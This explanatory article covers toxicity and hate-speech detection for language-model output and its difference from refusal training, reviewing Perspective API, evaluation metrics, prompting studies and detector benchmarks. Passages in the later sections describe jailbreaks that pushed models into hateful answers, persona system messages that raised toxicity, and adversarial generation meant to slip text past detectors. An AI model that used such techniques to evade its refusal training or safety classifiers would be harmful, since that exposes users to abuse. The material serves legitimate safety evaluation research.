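# Toxicity and hate speech detection in language model output, and how it differs from refusal training

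## Toxic text, harmful requests and the tools that score them

Toxicity detection is the automatic scoring of text for insults, slurs, threats and hate speech. Websites first used it on their readers' comments. From about 2019, researchers also applied it to the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they sometimes produced abuse that nobody had asked for. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline requests for help with something harmful, such as a fraud or a break-in, even when both the request and the answer would be polite.

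### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation $x_1,\dots,x_n$ after a prompt $c$ is therefore a product over the steps:

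$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each token the model picks changes the probabilities of those that follow. After "The man in the stands shouted" and an opening quotation mark, swearwords become fairly likely, since such sentences often contain them. Because the sampling is partly random, the same prompt can produce a harmless sentence on one run and an insult on the next. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for much later work. It used a common procedure called nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. The study limited each continuation to 20 tokens.

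A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, two OpenAI models in the 2020 tests, are base models.

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, typically on example conversations and then on judgements of which of two answers is better (preference training). The chat model follows instructions and holds a conversation. It still produces one token at a time, but the further training has changed which continuations are likely.

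Chat models raised the second concern, malicious requests, which are prompts that ask for help with something harmful, however politely worded. A refusal is an answer that declines a request. Developers train models to refuse mostly during the further training, by including malicious requests and rewarding answers that decline them. A base model, which has not had this training, continues a malicious request as it would any other text.

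### Toxicity and hate speech

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that in 2017 launched Perspective API, a free toxicity detector that other programs can call. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition is meant for people who run comment sections, and it does not depend on whether a comment is true, legal or dangerous.

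Even the clause about leaving is open to dispute. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical review of the tool's use in research, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts had disappeared from their feeds. They also cite a Twitter study in which toxic conversations grew larger and deeper reply trees than civil ones. The same remark can apparently drive one reader away and keep another in the discussion, so a detector can't predict one effect that holds for every reader.

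Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. "You are an idiot", written to a stranger on a forum, is toxic but is not hate speech. A measured paragraph arguing that the followers of some religion are unfit to vote is hate speech, even if it contains no rude words. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, call slurs, explicit insults and profanity overt toxicity. They class sarcasm, condescension and microaggressions as implicit toxicity, which they consider harder to label and detect.

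Perspective returns separate scores for several attributes besides toxicity: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Identity attack comes closest to hate speech, and some researchers use it as a stand-in while acknowledging that the two differ. Hartmann and colleagues complain that others frame their question in terms of hate speech but report the general toxicity score. The attributes may also be less distinct than their names suggest. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of tweets, found a median correlation of 0.85 among the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack, and the researchers averaged them. In practice, researchers who report "toxicity" are reporting whatever their detector learned to score.

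### How a toxicity detector is made

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the method in enough detail to follow. The work was a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, and Perspective grew out of it. The paper deals with personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity, but the steps are the same.

The team started with 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. In a random sample of 37,611, only 0.9% were attacks, which gives a classifier few examples to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

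At least ten crowd-workers, who had each passed a short test, judged each comment. They often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This was in line with other studies of online abuse, and it meant choosing how to combine the ratings into one label. If seven out of ten raters see an attack, a majority vote labels the comment "attack", while keeping the proportion labels it 0.7.

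The third step is to train a classifier. The team represented each comment by the short runs of characters in it, which copes better with misspelled expletives than a list of whole words does. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$H(y,\hat{y})=-\sum_i y_i\log\hat{y}_i$$

For the comment labeled 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.61 (with natural logarithms), while a more confident prediction of 0.95 gives about 0.93. The classifier therefore minimizes its loss by matching the split among raters. Wulczyn and colleagues found that proportional labels also improved its predictions of the majority vote. The finished classifier matched the judgments of other human raters as well as the pooled opinion of three crowd-workers did.

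Perspective used the same method on a larger scale. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed the process from interviews and documentation. Crowd-workers, again at least ten per comment, rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" without seeing the surrounding conversation. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reproduces a surviving set of instructions, which describes a "not toxic" comment as neutral, civil or even nice. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. The instructions to raters joined the two conditions with "or", as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so a rude remark that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic in the training data.

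An early production version of the classifier converted words into numerical vectors and passed them to a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that works on the raw bytes of a comment, which makes it less vulnerable to odd spellings, emoji and mixtures of languages. It first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, half of them from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from web pages in many languages. It then trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Its main output is a number from 0 to 1.

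### What the number means, and where to cut it

Jigsaw's documentation, quoted by Rieder and Skop, describes the score as how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6. Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a data set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which no real forum resembles.

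The objection has some force. Suppose that nine out of ten comments with a score of 0.9 in the balanced set are toxic. In a forum that otherwise resembles that set but where only 1% of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. The odds that a comment with that score is toxic then fall from 9:1 to 9:99, so only about one in twelve such comments is toxic. The ranking of comments still holds in the new forum, but the score can no longer be read literally as a probability.

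To act on a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. Talk, a program for running comment sections, had a default of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above the threshold, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a human moderator. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often set thresholds ad hoc and left them out of their published papers.

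Two measures describe what a threshold does. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, by the judgement of human raters. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. With $TP$ for toxic texts flagged, $FP$ for harmless texts flagged and $FN$ for toxic texts missed:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

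$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags 120 comments, 80 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. At 0.8 it flags only 50, 45 of them correctly, so precision rises to 0.90, but recall falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.60. A newspaper that deletes flagged comments automatically might still prefer the higher threshold, because it would wrongly remove five comments instead of 40. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the comments.

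Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.97, but a detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes at the threshold a researcher uses.

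### From comments to model output

The detectors were developed without language models in mind, and researchers adopted them largely because there was too much text for people to label. A model can write more in an afternoon than a team of raters could label in a year, and Gehman and colleagues also wanted to score the models' training data, which came to at least 80 gigabytes of text. Perspective was free, took about a tenth of a second per text and returned a score that researchers could average. It also seemed suitable because the base models of the time had learned from web text, and their worst output looked much like the worst online comments.

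Gehman and colleagues ran a small check of how well Perspective's scores agreed with human judgement. Three of them judged 100 web documents written by people and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Their judgements matched Perspective's in 88% of pairwise comparisons for the web documents and 80% for the GPT-2 texts, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. The figures are rough because the samples were small, but they suggest that Perspective was somewhat less reliable on model output, which researchers were about to use it to score.

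Researchers have widely used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. Among 223 papers that used it, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Later tests found that its scores were biased and shifted whenever Jigsaw retrained the detector. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

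### Wording and content

Whether a text is toxic and whether it helps someone do harm are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur.

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic wording** | A history lesson that quotes a slur to explain how people used it. Scores high. | A threatening message, full of insults, for sending to a named person. Scores high. |
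| **Civil wording** | A recipe for bread. Scores near zero. | A courteous, well-organised answer that assists a crime. Scores near zero. |

A toxicity detector and a judge of harm would agree on the recipe and the threatening message. The history lesson is a false alarm, and Hartmann and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors, in which Perspective flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves and replies that argue against hate. The courteous answer's low score is correct by Jigsaw's definition, because its tone would not make anyone leave a discussion. A better toxicity detector would give it the same score. Catching it takes either a model that refuses the request or a safety classifier, which compares requests and answers with a written list of harms.

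Researchers do not always distinguish failing to refuse from producing toxic text. Dan and colleagues, whose survey covers both malicious requests and toxic output, call safety failure and the eliciting of toxicity "two views of the same problem". The two overlap when a model agrees to write a threatening message, since the message is itself abusive. But a model that courteously answers a request it should have refused has failed to refuse without producing any toxic text.

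## Prompting studies of how often models produce toxic text

Researchers measure how readily a language model writes toxic text by giving it the opening of a passage, letting it continue several times, and scoring the continuations for toxicity. The results depend heavily on which openings they choose.

### Sentence openings that name a group

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten short openings, five about jobs ("XYZ worked as") and five about reputation ("XYZ was known for"). They replaced XYZ with a mention of a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person, and collected 500 continuations from GPT-2 for each combination of group and type of opening. In one example, GPT-2 continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years". For the White man, it produced a list of jobs from police officer to president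 of the United States.

The sentence about the pimp contains no insult or swearword, and two common sentiment programs rated it neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called regard, which records whether a sentence makes readers think better or worse of the group it mentions. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. Three people labelled each of 360 sentences for both. The sentiment and regard labels had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about reputation but only 0.70 for sentences about jobs, where the wording is usually neutral and the negative impression comes from the job itself.

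A classifier trained on these labels then scored the rest of the continuations. With both types of opening, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than White people and about gay people than straight people. It wrote more negatively about women than men in sentences about jobs, where "prostitute" appeared often, but more negatively about men in sentences about reputation. The evidence is fairly weak, since the classifier was right just under 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences. The study also compared groups with one another, so it doesn't estimate how often a model produces abusive text in general.

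### Half-sentences from the web

To get prompts written by people, Gehman and colleagues split a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. After some filtering, about 22,000 prompts scored at least 0.5 on their own and were classed as toxic, and the other 77,000 as non-toxic.

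The team took equal numbers from each band because toxic sentences are rare on the web, and a random sample would have contained few of them. As a result, many of the non-toxic prompts are not typical harmless text. Half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only 22,000 of the first halves did. At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must therefore be the beginnings of sentences that turned toxic later.

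GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two configurations of CTRL each continued every prompt 25 times. GPT-1 was trained on books, GPT-2 on web pages, and GPT-3 on a much larger mixture of both. CTRL takes a code for the kind of text it should imitate. One configuration used the code for web text and the other used the code for Wikipedia.

### The metrics, with an example

Let $t$ be the detector's score, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of prompts and $c_{p,1},\dots,c_{p,K}$ the $K$ continuations of prompt $p$. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these over the prompts:

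$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{i}\,t(c_{p,i})$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more:

$$\text{TP}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{i}\,t(c_{p,i})\ge 0.5\right]$$

Later studies often add average toxicity, which is the mean score of all continuations:

$$\text{AT}=\frac{1}{K\,|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}t(c_{p,i})$$

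Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The first prompt's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second's score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The highest scores are 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is 0.45. One prompt out of two has a continuation above the threshold, which gives a toxicity probability of 0.5. The average toxicity is only 0.23, because five of the six continuations are mild.

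Gehman and colleagues reported the first two metrics, with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
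| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

It is easy to misread GPT-2's 0.48 as meaning that half of its continuations of harmless prompts were toxic. The figure means that about half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation had the same chance $q$ of being toxic, independently of the others, then

$$1-(1-q)^{25}=0.48\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.52^{1/25}\approx 0.026$$

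or about 2.6% per continuation. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives about 8%.

Prompts differ in how likely they are to lead to toxic text, which raises the average above 2.6%, the lowest value compatible with the published figure. For example, if 40% of the non-toxic prompts never led to toxic text and the rest all carried the same risk, that risk would be about 6.2% per continuation and the average over all prompts about 3.7%. Both original metrics describe the worst of many attempts, so they suit a company that will run its model millions of times but are a poor guide to a typical reply.

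### What made the base models turn toxic

The five models in the table have very similar figures. GPT-3 has roughly 1,400 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the version of GPT-2 tested, yet their figures differ by at most 0.02. The prompt affected toxicity much more than the choice of model. Some 1,225 prompts led each of the five models to produce at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended with an opening quotation mark or with words such as "full of", after which an insult is a fairly natural continuation. Prompts that contained swearwords also tended to produce more swearing, which fits the general tendency of language models to copy from the preceding text.

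The team also let the models write with no prompt, starting from the token that marks the beginning of a text. Over 25 attempts, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 and its toxicity probability was 0.33, which works out to about 1.6% per attempt. This per-attempt estimate is more reliable than the one above because all the attempts start from the same place. With 100 attempts, the expected maximum rose to 0.65. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 attempts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. Expected maximum toxicity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts.

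Unprompted text also gave the clearest hint about the role of training data. CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was much less toxic than the other models, and GPT-1 was more toxic, probably because the novels and other books it was trained on contained a lot of toxic language. But when the models were given prompts from the web, the Wikipedia setting lost most of its advantage. Gehman and colleagues also tried several ways of detoxifying GPT-2, which reduced toxic output but didn't eliminate it.

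### Languages, model size and further training

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, again sampled across four toxicity bands. They split whole documents rather than sentences in half, so their prompts averaged about 400 tokens. Toxic text was hard to find in some languages because one of their main sources already excluded pages containing words on a blocklist, so they machine-translated about 70,000 toxic prompts to fill the gap.

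They tested 62 models on 5,000 prompts per language, with ten continuations of up to 512 tokens each, and mainly reported average toxicity. It ranged from 0.078 for a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 to 0.328 for Pythia 6.9B, a base model. Gehman and colleagues reported higher numbers, but theirs are maxima rather than averages, and they used different prompts and continuation lengths.

Hindi and Czech prompts led to highly toxic continuations from all three multilingual model families that Jain and colleagues compared, while Russian and Dutch prompts led to the least toxic ones. The team concludes that toxicity falls as more training text is available in a language. The effect was small for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, whose average toxicity was 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. The largest model in the open BLOOMZ family was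 least toxic in languages with a middling amount of text. The comparison also depends on Perspective being equally strict in every language, and there is evidence that it scores German too high.

Differences in output length complicate comparisons between models. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many were of poor quality. A model that writes less has less opportunity to be offensive, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that safety training succeeded.

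The findings on size are less clear than the paper's abstract, which states that toxicity increases with model size. Across all base models, the correlation between size and toxicity was close to zero (0.015). The better evidence comes from Pythia, a family of base models of different sizes trained on the same data. Pythia models with at least a billion parameters were more toxic than the smallest, which has 70 million, but the increase levelled off at around 2.8 billion. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic language is rare enough in the training data that only a large enough model learns it. Chat models showed no consistent pattern. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, toxicity fell and then rose in the Llama 2 chat models, and rose and then fell in another family, Tulu 2, but the differences were small.

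Further training made a larger difference. Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Models trained to follow instructions scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, as did models that had also gone through preference training, and the two groups differed by only 0.02 standard deviations. Four methods of preference training gave nearly the same result when applied to the same data. The choice of training examples probably matters more for reducing toxicity than the choice of algorithm.

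Jain and colleagues also measured how closely the toxicity of continuations tracked that of their prompts. The correlation was 0.65 in base models. In preference-trained models it was 0.49 overall but only 0.16 for highly toxic prompts, which suggests that these models still match the tone of a polite prompt but are much less likely to match that of an abusive one.

### Personas

Developers building on a chat model can usually give it a system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used system messages to assign 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, telling the model to speak exactly like a given person. The personas included politicians, dictators, journalists and athletes, as well as plain descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

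The team asked each persona to say something bad about each of more than 120 topics, such as countries, religions and professions. They took five answers and kept the highest Perspective score. These scores averaged 0.11 without a persona and 0.62 with "a bad person". The team also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic text rather than declining and apologising. It answered 13% of them without a persona and 96% with "a bad person". ChatGPT's low toxicity without a persona was therefore partly due to refusals.

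The historical figures had a smaller effect, with dictators averaging 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. On 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which contain no request to say anything bad, the dictators reached only 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the model without a persona and 0.53 for "a nasty person". The toxicity of a persona's answers correlated at 0.7 with how bad an earlier OpenAI model judged that person to be, which suggests that the model was imitating the person's reputed behavior.

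The wording of the request also affected toxicity. Averaged over the personas, toxicity was 0.13 for "Say something good about", 0.17 for "Say something about" and 0.32 for "Say something toxic about". Even with the neutral wording, more than 8% of answers scored above 0.5.

Whether this is a failure depends on who wanted the persona. It is hardly a failure for a novelist who asked for a nasty character. Deshpande and colleagues worry more about users who don't know what the system message contains, such as students or patients using a product whose developer gave the chatbot a colourful personality. The study can't be used to estimate how common such products were, but it shows that measurements of a chat model in its default state may not hold for products built on it.

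### Chat models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies confirm that further training makes models less toxic, although most test small open models and none tests a 2026 flagship model. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two open models. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.35 to 0.19 for Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts, it fell from 0.84 to 0.56 for Llama and from 0.86 to 0.66 for Mistral. These figures are useful only for comparisons within the study, because the paper describes its "toxicity probability" as an average score but reports values of up to 99% alongside maximum scores of about 0.85, and an average cannot exceed a maximum.

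Current chat models usually decline when someone openly asks for abuse. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku refused every such request, including one for a message telling someone they are worthless. Toxic responses were much more common in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of the responses from four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models were toxic. The figure was 38% for Llama 3 8B, which had refused every request for abuse in *TriEval*.

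The two results are compatible. A request for an insult closely resembles the examples developers use in refusal training. A hostile statement contains no request to refuse, and the model may continue in the same hostile tone. Some of the 38% may also be false alarms, since detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of texts that mention minorities.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate speech with a mixture of old and new models. They used three negative and three positive or neutral prompts about each of 34 identity groups. They sent each prompt both on its own and inside two jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model past its refusal training. Each model gave 1,836 answers. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, produced no hate speech, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful answers. GPT-4 had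 produced 312 hateful answers in the original study, and Becker and colleagues found that both jailbreaks had stopped working on it. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455. Another language model labelled the answers, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between the developers is far too large for labelling errors to explain.

Jailbreaks accounted for 4,320 of the 5,054 hateful answers in the whole study. However, attackers don't always need jailbreaks. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) had a second language model repeatedly rephrase prompts in natural language, and the rephrased prompts drew more toxic answers from the tested models than existing prompt collections did.

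*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a broader survey of models, also used jailbreaks and scored the answers with Perspective. Most models had low average toxicity scores, with a few extreme cases, and open models did about as well as proprietary ones. The low scores suggest that most models produced little abusive language, but they don't establish that the models resisted the jailbreaks, since a polite answer scores low even if it helps with a crime.

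### From test prompts to ordinary use

The share of replies in which users meet toxic text depends on what they write. If $u(p)$ is the share of all user messages that consist of prompt $p$, and $r(p)$ is the chance that the model answers $p$ with toxic text, the overall rate is

$$R=\sum_{p}u(p)\,r(p)$$

A prompting study estimates $r(p)$ for each of its prompts and weights them equally, with no information about $u(p)$. RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts both include far more toxic material than people normally write, so their averages should be much higher than $R$.

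A comparison by Jain and colleagues supports this. They ran several multilingual models on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT, translated into other languages, and found lower toxicity than with their own web prompts. This result still doesn't estimate toxicity in everyday use, because they sampled the messages across the same four toxicity bands. Dan and colleagues describe TET, a set of 2,546 prompts from a million real conversations. Its makers picked prompts that expose toxic behaviour that gets past safety measures, so it can't be used to estimate how frequent that behaviour is. Jain and colleagues also tested the models without the safety classifiers that companies may run on a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

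All these figures also depend on the detector's accuracy. Sheng and colleagues' example of the pimp shows how a degrading sentence can get past a program that looks for negative wording. False alarms matter more for the worst-case metrics, because taking the highest of 25 scores gives the detector 25 chances to raise one. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. The chance of at least one flag per prompt is then $1-0.99^{25}\approx 0.22$, so the model's measured toxicity probability would be nearly half of GPT-2's.

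## Tests of the detectors against human labels

In a small check by Gehman and colleagues, Perspective API agreed with human raters less often on GPT-2's output than on web documents. The gap was eight percentage points, but with 100 texts of each kind, that is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish missed abuse from false alarms. Later tests used thousands of texts and measured both kinds of error.

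### Hate speech without slurs

A detector trained on rude comments may rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. To test this, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. About half are toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

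The team started with a few sentences written by people, taking harmless ones from news articles and blog posts and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. When they gave GPT-3 a list of either harmless or toxic sentences about one group, it usually added another of the same kind. They read the results, added the best ones to the list, and repeated this until they had 20 to 50 examples per group. Because the examples contained no slurs, most of the new sentences contained none either.

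This produced 260,012 of the statements. For the other 14,174, the team used a procedure called ALICE, which brings a toxicity detector into the writing process and looks for sentences that the detector gets wrong. It ranks each candidate for the next token $w_{i+1}$ by a weighted sum:

$$\lambda_L\log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i})+\lambda_C\log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term is GPT-3's probability for the token, which keeps the sentence fluent. The second is the probability that the detector gives to the wrong label for the text so far. Each term had a weight of 0.5. The team used ALICE to produce harmless sentences that the detector rated as toxic and toxic sentences that it rated as harmless.

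Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples of both errors from five classifiers, including Perspective. A claim that members of a group had been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment" passed as harmless, while a sentence condemning child abuse, racism and sexism was labeled hateful. The two errors probably have a common cause. In one older collection of social media posts, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a detector trained on it could do well by treating any mention as a sign of toxicity. Such a detector would flag harmless remarks about Jewish people and miss contempt that uses none of the familiar words.

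ToxiGen labels a statement toxic if GPT-3 wrote it in response to a prompt listing toxic examples. Human raters checked a subset and judged 94.5% of the statements labeled toxic to be hate speech. But the team chose some of the statements because they could mislead a detector, so error rates on ToxiGen are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary text. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing detectors by 7% to 19% on three collections of implicit hate speech written by people, which is a stronger result than the error rates. Much of the detectors' weakness therefore seems to have come from their training data, and developers could reduce it.

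### Eight detectors on the output of six models

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, tested detectors on a wider range of model output. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open models: Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT. The team used the simple prompts that Becker and colleagues later repeated, each on its own and inside two jailbreaks, and ran everything three times:

$$6\ \text{prompts}\times 34\ \text{groups}\times 3\ \text{versions}\times 3\ \text{repeats}\times 6\ \text{models}=11{,}016\ \text{answers}$$

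Two members of the team labelled each answer as hate speech, not hate speech or a refusal, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.846, much higher than the 0.45 among the crowd-workers who rated Wikipedia comments for Wulczyn and colleagues. Removing the 3,178 refusals left 7,838 answers, of which 3,641 were hateful.

The F1 scores below are macro-averaged, so each is the mean of the F1 for hate speech and the F1 for harmless text. The last column gives scores on comments that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

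| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
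| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Perspective came close to the best detectors overall but did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's less natural writing, more varied vocabulary and more frequent swearing. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some of these samples were compliments with a swearword for emphasis.

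The published figures show how much of the drop was due to false alarms. Perspective was right about only 46.3% of GPT-4's 726 harmless samples, so it cleared about 336 and wrongly flagged 390. GPT-4 wrote just 321 hateful samples. (The replication gives this number as 312, but only 321 fits the total.) If Perspective had caught every one of them, its scores would have been

$$F_1^{\text{hate}}=\frac{2\cdot 321}{2\cdot 321+390}\approx 0.62,\qquad F_1^{\text{harmless}}=\frac{2\cdot 336}{2\cdot 336+390}\approx 0.63$$

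with a mean of about 0.63. The actual score was 0.621, so Perspective must have missed very little of GPT-4's hate speech. Nearly all of the drop came from false alarms. Anyone who had used Perspective to count hate speech in these answers would have found more than twice as much as the human labellers did.

All eight detectors did worse on the human comments than on the model-written samples as a whole, the reverse of what Gehman and colleagues' check suggested. The prompts may explain this, because simple requests for negative statements tend to produce blunt hate speech. Shen and colleagues describe their set-up as a best case for the detectors. How well a detector does probably depends less on whether a person or a model wrote the text than on how openly hateful the text is and how much harmless swearing there is around it.

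Results also varied between identity groups. On model-written text, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for samples about gay people to 0.933 for samples about Christians. When the team replaced one word at a time with a placeholder to see how the score changed, "gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's classifier and TweetHate. *HateBench* and its replication both found that someone who deliberately disguises hate speech can usually get it past the detectors.

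### The 2026 replication

For their replication, Becker and colleagues added GPT-OSS, GPT-5-nano and Mistral-Instruct to the original six models. GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano produced no hate speech this time, so their output can be used to measure false alarms but not to test whether detectors would recognise hate speech from OpenAI's newer models.

The team couldn't label 16,524 answers by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. To check its accuracy, they also had it label the original 7,838 samples, and its labels matched the human ones in 86.4% of cases. Of the 1,066 mismatches, 748 were harmless samples that it labelled hateful and 270 were hateful samples that it labelled harmless. Its labels differed from the human ones on 28.9% of OPT's samples but only 6.2% of GPT-3.5's. The team also labelled a further 900 answers from the new collection, and GPT-5-mini matched their labels on 87.6% of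 them.

GPT-5-mini's F1 for hate speech on the original samples was 0.865, practically the same as the best detector's score in *HateBench*, so using it as the judge can't settle small differences between detectors. Its labels may also be biased towards some detectors. OpenAI's newer moderation classifier came first on every measure in the new collection, and Becker and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI also made the judge.

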